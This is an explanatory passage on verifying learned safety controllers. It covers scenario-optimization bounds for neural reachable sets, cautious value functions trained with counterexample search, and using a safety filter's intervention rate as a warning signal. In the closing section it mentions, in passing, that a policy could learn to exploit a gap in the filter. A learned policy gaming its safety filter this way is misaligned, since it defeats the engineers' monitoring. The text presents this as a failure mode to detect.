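Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which gives N = 75,683 runs. Raising the confidence adds relatively few runs because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, but halving ε doubles N.

Lin and Bansal tested the method on a simulated car that has to avoid a circle, using a value function they had deliberately undertrained. The correction raised the threshold to 0.37 metres, more than the circle's radius of 0.25 metres. In a further check from a million states in the corrected set, the failure rate was 3 in a million. But the higher threshold removed safe states at every heading of the car, even though most of the original errors were at one heading. They then sorted the states into ten groups by predicted margin and corrected each group separately, which made the recovered set 35 per cent larger.

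A single badly misjudged state can still raise the threshold a great deal. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures and weaken the guarantee accordingly. If k of N runs fail, the unsafe share of the set is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, when

sum over i from 0 to k of (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

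The left side is the chance of k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. With k = 0, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the formula for episodes without failures. For three simulated cars avoiding one another, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent increased the volume of the set from 0.56 to 0.81.

This method comes from scenario optimization, which draws conclusions about all possible cases from a random sample. Lin and Bansal also derived a bound from conformal prediction, a common way to attach error rates to a model's predictions, and proved that the two bounds are identical. Reporting both therefore provides no more evidence than reporting one.

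The bound holds for any value function and fallback policy, including those trained with SAC, as long as both stay fixed. It also assumes independent samples and a simulator that matches the real system. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances, such as strong gusts, to future work.

The bound limits the unsafe share of the set, which can differ greatly from the share of trips that end in failure. If the unsafe part is 0.05 per cent of the claimed set but lies across the shortest route to the goal, a task policy could enter it on every trip. Sampling states from the task policy's trips would address this, but the result would hold only for that policy.

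### Value functions that err on the cautious side

Instead of correcting an optimistic value function afterwards, Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train one to be cautious from the start. Its estimates are guaranteed to be cautious if two conditions hold:

- The value never exceeds the current margin.
- Wherever the value is zero or more, some available control keeps it from falling as time passes.

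If a state has a value of 2 metres, a controller that follows the second condition keeps the value at 2 metres or more. The first condition then keeps the margin at 2 metres or more, so the state is safe. The value function may still classify some safe states as unsafe, but it can't classify an unsafe state as safe.

The network's output layer starts from a smoothed version of the margin and can only subtract from it, so the first condition holds almost exactly by construction. Training only encourages the second condition, by penalizing violations and otherwise favoring as large a claimed safe set as possible. Training on the usual equation for safety values works less well for this purpose. Jang and Xiao prove that a function satisfying that equation almost everywhere can lie above the true value but not below it, so any remaining error would be on the unsafe side.

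Training includes a search for counterexamples, which are arrangements of nearby obstacles where the network breaks the second condition. The search scans thousands of random arrangements, adjusts them to make the violations worse and adds the worst cases to the training data. On 2 million arrangements kept out of training, the violation rate was 0.22 per cent without the search and 0.08 per cent with it. Adding the same number of ordinary training points reduced it only to 0.16 per cent. Even with the search, the second condition still fails in places, and Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee.

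The network was tested on a simulated car among round obstacles, where the true safe set could be computed. In nine settings with at most six obstacles nearby, the tests found no unsafe states labelled as safe and no collisions. All six competing methods mislabelled unsafe states or had collisions. The network still correctly labelled 97 to 99.9 per cent of the safe states.

In more crowded scenes, the network merges neighbouring obstacles into larger ones. One such scene contained 784 false-safe points on the grid used for checking. All of them involved merged obstacles larger than any in training, so a simple range check would have flagged them. In another crowded setting, 2 of 48,000 runs ended in a collision despite starting from safe states. The value function had classified those states correctly, and the errors came from the controller derived from it.

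A simulated drone with ten state variables collided in 0.004 to 0.16 per cent of runs. "Safe" in all these tests means avoiding a collision for one second. The tests also assume exactly known dynamics and no disturbances, so they provide little evidence about a real drone in wind.

### The intervention rate as a warning

Once a system is in use, the filter's intervention rate is easy to monitor, and a sudden rise is worth investigating. The most obvious explanation is that the task policy has become worse, especially after an update. But the surroundings may also have become more difficult, or a faulty sensor may be making harmless actions look dangerous. The robot may be stuck because the policy keeps proposing the same blocked action. A policy trained with the filter active may also have learned to rely on the filter to brake.

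The logs can help separate these causes. If the previous version of the policy triggers just as many overrides in the recorded states, the update is probably not the cause. If the overrides all come from one place, the policy may be stuck there. At a normal rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 steps would contain about 20 overrides, with a standard deviation of 4.4 if they were independent. Overrides usually come in bursts, though, so comparing whole episodes gives fewer false alarms.

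A low intervention rate is weak evidence that a policy and its filter can be relied on, because the filter intervenes only when it detects a danger. Suppose a policy proposes 20 unsafe actions in 1,000 steps and the filter catches 18, but after a sensor fault it catches only 10. If there are no needless overrides, the intervention rate falls from 1.8 to 1.0 per cent, while the number of unsafe actions that get through rises from 2 to 10. The rate would also fall if the policy learned to exploit a gap in the filter or encountered fewer obstacles.

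The engineer needs a measure of danger that doesn't depend on the filter's judgement, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle in each episode, measured by a separate sensor if possible. If overrides become rarer while near misses become more common, the filter is probably missing unsafe actions. Each override is also a small test of the safety critic, because the fallback policy takes control and the engineer can check in the log whether the margin stays as large as the critic predicted.
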